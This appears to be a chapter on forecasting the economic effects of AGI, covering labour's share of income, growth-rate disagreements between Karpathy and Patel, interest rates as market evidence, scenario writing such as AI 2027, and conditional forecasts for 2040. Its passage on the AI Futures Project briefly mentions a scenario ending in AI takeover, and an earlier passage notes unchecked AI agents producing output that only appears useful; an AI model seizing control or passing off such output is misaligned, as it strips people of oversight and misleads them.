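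A single exception to automation can overturn the result about labour's share. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) supposes that one essential kind of physical work can never be automated, and that physical and cognitive work always earn fixed shares of income. If the physical share is 40%, workers continue to receive 40% of all income. A tenfold increase in cognitive work then raises both output and wages about fourfold. Whether people receive almost none of the income or 40% of it therefore depends on what physical work robots can do.

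Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that labour's declining share accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They expect further automation to raise wages in all twelve industrialised countries they examined. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that AI lowers labour's share once it can replace workers fairly easily, but lowers wages only once it can replace them more easily still. Between those thresholds, workers get a smaller share of a larger income and end up better off. Autor and Kausik's historical data comes from before the second threshold, so it can't show what happens beyond it.

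Some workers could lose pay along the way even if wages end up higher. Restrepo finds that if computing power is the constraint, companies automate gradually and total wages rise smoothly. If companies are waiting for better algorithms instead, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some workers' pay. Rising pay in a profession is also poor evidence that it is safe from automation. As Patel suggested to Karpathy, when AI can do 99% of a job, the people who do the last 1% become very valuable and their pay rises, until AI can do that too and their pay collapses.

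*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that if companies use far more AI agents than people can check, some of the output will use up real resources while only appearing useful. Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links have been automated, but breaking one link can do great damage. AI could therefore cause harm well before it produces most of the wealth.

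### Two per cent or a century in a decade

Karpathy expected AGI in about ten years and economic growth to stay near 2% a year after it arrived. He had looked for the effect of computers and smartphones in GDP figures and couldn't find it, because each had spread too slowly to visibly change the growth rate. He regards AI as a continuation of centuries of automation, and told Patel that an intelligence explosion would be "business as usual".

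Patel objected that AGI would itself be labour, and that billions of extra minds could start companies and invent things without anyone having to work out where to deploy them. He cited Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which grew by 10% or more a year for decades when many capable people had the opportunity to work. Growth had also risen tenfold before, from about 0.2% to 2% with the Industrial Revolution, and he expected a similar jump to roughly 20%. Karpathy replied that this assumed a sudden change for which he could find no precedent, though he said he was open to persuasion. The two cities are an imperfect comparison because they grew fast partly by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere.

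The weak-link formula suggests one reason for the disagreement. Karpathy's definition of AGI includes physical work, but he told Patel that people usually leave it out, which by his guess leaves only 10% to 20% of the economy. If AI could do an unlimited amount of that work, and the elasticity was one half, output would rise by 11% to 25%. Spread over a decade, that adds between one and a little over two percentage points to yearly growth, and then the effect ends. Growth of 3% or 4% for ten years would be unusual for a rich country but far below Patel's 20%. To get 20%, AI would also have to do most physical work, or speed up science enough to transform it.

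Other forecasters expect much more. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei suggested that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years. If the whole economy fit a century of 2% annual growth into one decade, it would grow by 22% a year. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest case that Jones and Tonetti consider. It predicts at least 30%, mainly because it expects automation to come sooner than they assume.

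| Yearly growth | Where the figure comes from | Time to double | Economy at end of 2040 (end of 2035 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Karpathy | 35 years | 1.1 |
| 13% | Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, for 2040 | 5.7 years | 1.8 |
| 20% | Patel | 3.8 years | 2.5 |
| 22% | a century of progress in a decade | 3.5 years | 2.7 |
| 30% | Bayesian Investor, for 2040 | 2.6 years | 3.7 |

The last column assumes that each rate holds for all five years. Hanson's most extreme figure doesn't fit in the table. In 2008, he compared the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, and suggested that the economy might one day double every two weeks. If energy use grew as quickly, after about six months it would match all the sunlight reaching the Earth. His estimate was also based on very few past jumps.

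GDP may also be a poor guide to how strange life becomes. Karpathy expects steady growth in a world that feels "extremely foreign", where competing AI systems do more and more while fewer people understand what is going on. Damien Sullivan made the same point in the 1998 debate involving Finney and colleagues. He imagined people dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist noticed only a modest rise in national output.

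### What interest rates show

If investors expected enormous growth, long-term interest rates ought to be high. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. In the standard formula,

real interest rate = impatience + *c* × growth

where *c* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If *c* is 1 and growth rises from 2% to 20%, the interest rate rises by 18 percentage points. A serious risk of extinction would push rates up too, since nobody saves for a future they don't expect to see. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued from this that low long-term rates were evidence against transformative AI arriving soon. In 2025 the American government could still borrow for thirty years at roughly 2.5% above inflation.

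That yield rules out less than it seems to. Suppose interest rates stay at 2% without AGI but rise to 20% after nine years with it. A bond that pays $1 after thirty years is worth 55 cents today in the first case and 2 cents in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, the bond is worth about 28 cents, for a yield of only 4.3%. A 90% chance of the AGI case would raise the yield to about 9%, so investors as a group clearly weren't almost certain of explosive growth. But the difference between a 2% and a 2.5% yield corresponds to a 14% chance of it, and government debt or inflation risk could explain such a small difference equally well.

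Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested this more directly by looking at American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, whereas we would expect them to rise if the releases had made investors more confident of rapid growth. Investors may instead have become less worried about extreme outcomes, good or bad. They may also expect the gains to go to other people and so want to save more. We therefore can't infer what investors believe from bond prices without knowing why they save.

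### What a scenario can get right

Detailed scenarios such as *AI 2027* are the least reliable predictions because so many steps have to come true. A scenario with twenty steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, has a 12% chance of happening in full, even ignoring whether the dates are right.

Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that their task is hard, comparing it to predicting the course of a third world war, but argue that writing out one possible future in full makes people notice questions they would otherwise miss. They wrote their scenario one period at a time, drawing on comments from more than 100 readers and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how companies and governments might respond.

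A scenario can be right about the order of events and what causes them even if every date is wrong. Kokotajlo's first attempt, from August 2021, got many things wrong, but it predicted more than a year before ChatGPT that AI would reason step by step in writing, that companies would spend $100 million on a single training run and that governments would restrict exports of AI chips. A chip company that read it could have prepared for export controls without knowing the year. The central claim of *AI 2027* is that automating coding leads to automating AI research, which then speeds up everything else. If that happens in 2029, the scenario will have been right about the most important part despite getting the dates wrong. It will have failed if research doesn't speed up after AI automates coding, even if the coding milestone arrives on time.

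The AI Futures Project's scenario becomes much less definite after the intelligence explosion. *Our first project* describes two endings, an AI takeover and a sort of utopia. The group wrote the second ending from roughly the same premises to show a more hopeful outcome. A reader who accepts everything up to the point where the endings diverge therefore still doesn't know whether people will be in charge afterwards. Vingean uncertainty would lead us to expect this, since the endings depend on the AI's goals.

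A scenario can also be a proposal. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which the group recommends but does not predict. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, to help governments plan. The scenarios vary in how fast AI develops and whether one actor dominates, and they include a plateau. Each has two possible endings, so a government can test a policy against ten futures and see where it fails. A set of scenarios is useful for planning partly because they conflict, and Vinge considered it natural that his own were not consistent with one another.

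### How quickly accuracy fades

Long-range forecasts are often bad even without superintelligence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting predictions from political and economic experts and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund found that even a year ahead, the consensus of economic forecasters had predicted only two of the 60 recessions around the world in the 1990s.

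But some things stay predictable for much longer. In 1958 the United Nations projected a world population of about 6.3 billion in 2000, which was only about 3% too high. Von Foerster's doomsday curve, published two years later, was 13% too high for the same date. Tetlock and colleagues later scored forecasts that ran up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Slow processes with a known mechanism are easier to forecast than events that depend on a few decisions.

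The ability to predict seems more likely to fade gradually than to end at a fixed point, as Hanson argued against Vinge, but AGI could make it fade much faster. Population is predictable because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born, and power grids are predictable because they take years to build. If AI speeds up construction or medicine, some of these processes will no longer be slow enough to predict as far ahead. If forecasts lose accuracy because of how much changes, rather than how many years pass, then a tenfold increase in the speed of change would shrink the five years over which Tetlock's experts retained some accuracy to six months. A forecaster in 2034 might then be able to predict little beyond 2035, even though prediction didn't become impossible on any particular date.

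### Planning for 2040

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk about long-term thinking, Vinge (2007) still considered the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. But he thought events after it were as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm", so long-term plans made sense mainly for a future without a singularity.

Vinge imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which programmers never learn to make good use of faster hardware. Huge software projects fail so badly that companies abandon them, demand for better chips disappears, and hardware stops improving even though it has not reached a physical limit. By 2040 in this scenario, ageing nerds are wandering around old people's homes asking where the singularity is. In a 2005 talk, he had proposed a mock law that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold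 increase in power adds the same small amount of effectiveness.

Vinge sketched three long-term futures. Nuclear war might destroy civilisation, since the weapons remained after the Cold War. Civilisation might instead reach a "Golden Age", with a smaller population and a high standard of living for everyone. Or it might repeatedly collapse and recover in a "Wheel of Time", which he found much more plausible than the Golden Age. He recommended research on longer lifespans, because people who expected to be alive in 500 years would plan that far ahead. He also recommended self-sufficient settlements in space, so that one disaster could not kill everybody, and wanted the cost of reaching orbit to fall at least tenfold to support them.

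The talk also lists signs to watch for. As of December 2026, they are evidence against an Age of Failed Dreams, because AI writes most of the leading companies' code and those companies want more chips than they can get. But progress could still stall before AGI, and a plan for 2040 has to allow for that.

A forecaster can deal with both possibilities by making a conditional forecast for each and weighting them:

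chance of an event = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

The chance of an event is *pq* + (1 − *p*)*b*, where *p* is the chance of AGI by 2035, *q* is the chance of the event if AGI arrives by then, and *b* is its chance if it doesn't. For example, the American economy would have to grow by an average of about 5% a year to be more than twice as large in 2040 as in 2026. As an illustration, *p* could be 60% and *q* could be 50%. Growth that fast is very unlikely without AGI, but AGI might still arrive between 2036 and 2040, so *b* could be 5%. With these values, the chance that the economy more than doubles is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 32%.

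Suppose Vinge is right and nobody can estimate *q*. Since *q* must still lie between 0 and 100%, the answer lies between 2% and 62%. The width of that range always equals *p*.

| Chance of AGI by 2035 | Lowest possible answer | Highest possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| 60% | 2% | 62% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 90.5% |

Someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 10% chance can make a fairly good forecast for 2040 while knowing nothing about the world after AGI, but someone who gives it a 90% chance can't. This applies to forecasts of how likely an event is, but not to forecasts of averages. If the economy after AGI might be anything from ruined to forty times as large, its average size in 2040, weighted by probability, could still fall anywhere in a wide range, even if AGI is unlikely.

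The range narrows if only part of the AGI case is unpredictable. In his 2005 talk, Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, in which the transition takes years, from a hard one, which might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He thought a hard takeoff was quite possibly beyond any rational planning. Suppose the 60% for AGI consists of 50% for a soft takeoff and 10% for a hard one. If a forecaster uses growth models to put the chance of a doubled economy after a soft takeoff at 40%, and has no estimate for a hard one, the overall chance of a doubled economy lies between 22% and 32%. The 40% is also uncertain because the growth models may be wrong, but people can disagree about it as they do about other economic forecasts.

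Planners can also act without estimating what a project would be worth after AGI, by assuming it would be worth nothing. Suppose a city is considering a reservoir that would pay off by 2040 only if AGI hasn't arrived by 2035. If *p* is the probability that AGI arrives by 2035, the reservoir is worth building only if its benefits without AGI are at least 1/(1 − *p*) times its cost. That is 2.5 times the cost if *p* is 60%, and ten times if *p* is 90%. The assumption is deliberately harsh, because people will probably still need water after AGI. It might better fit a thirty-year training scheme for a single profession.
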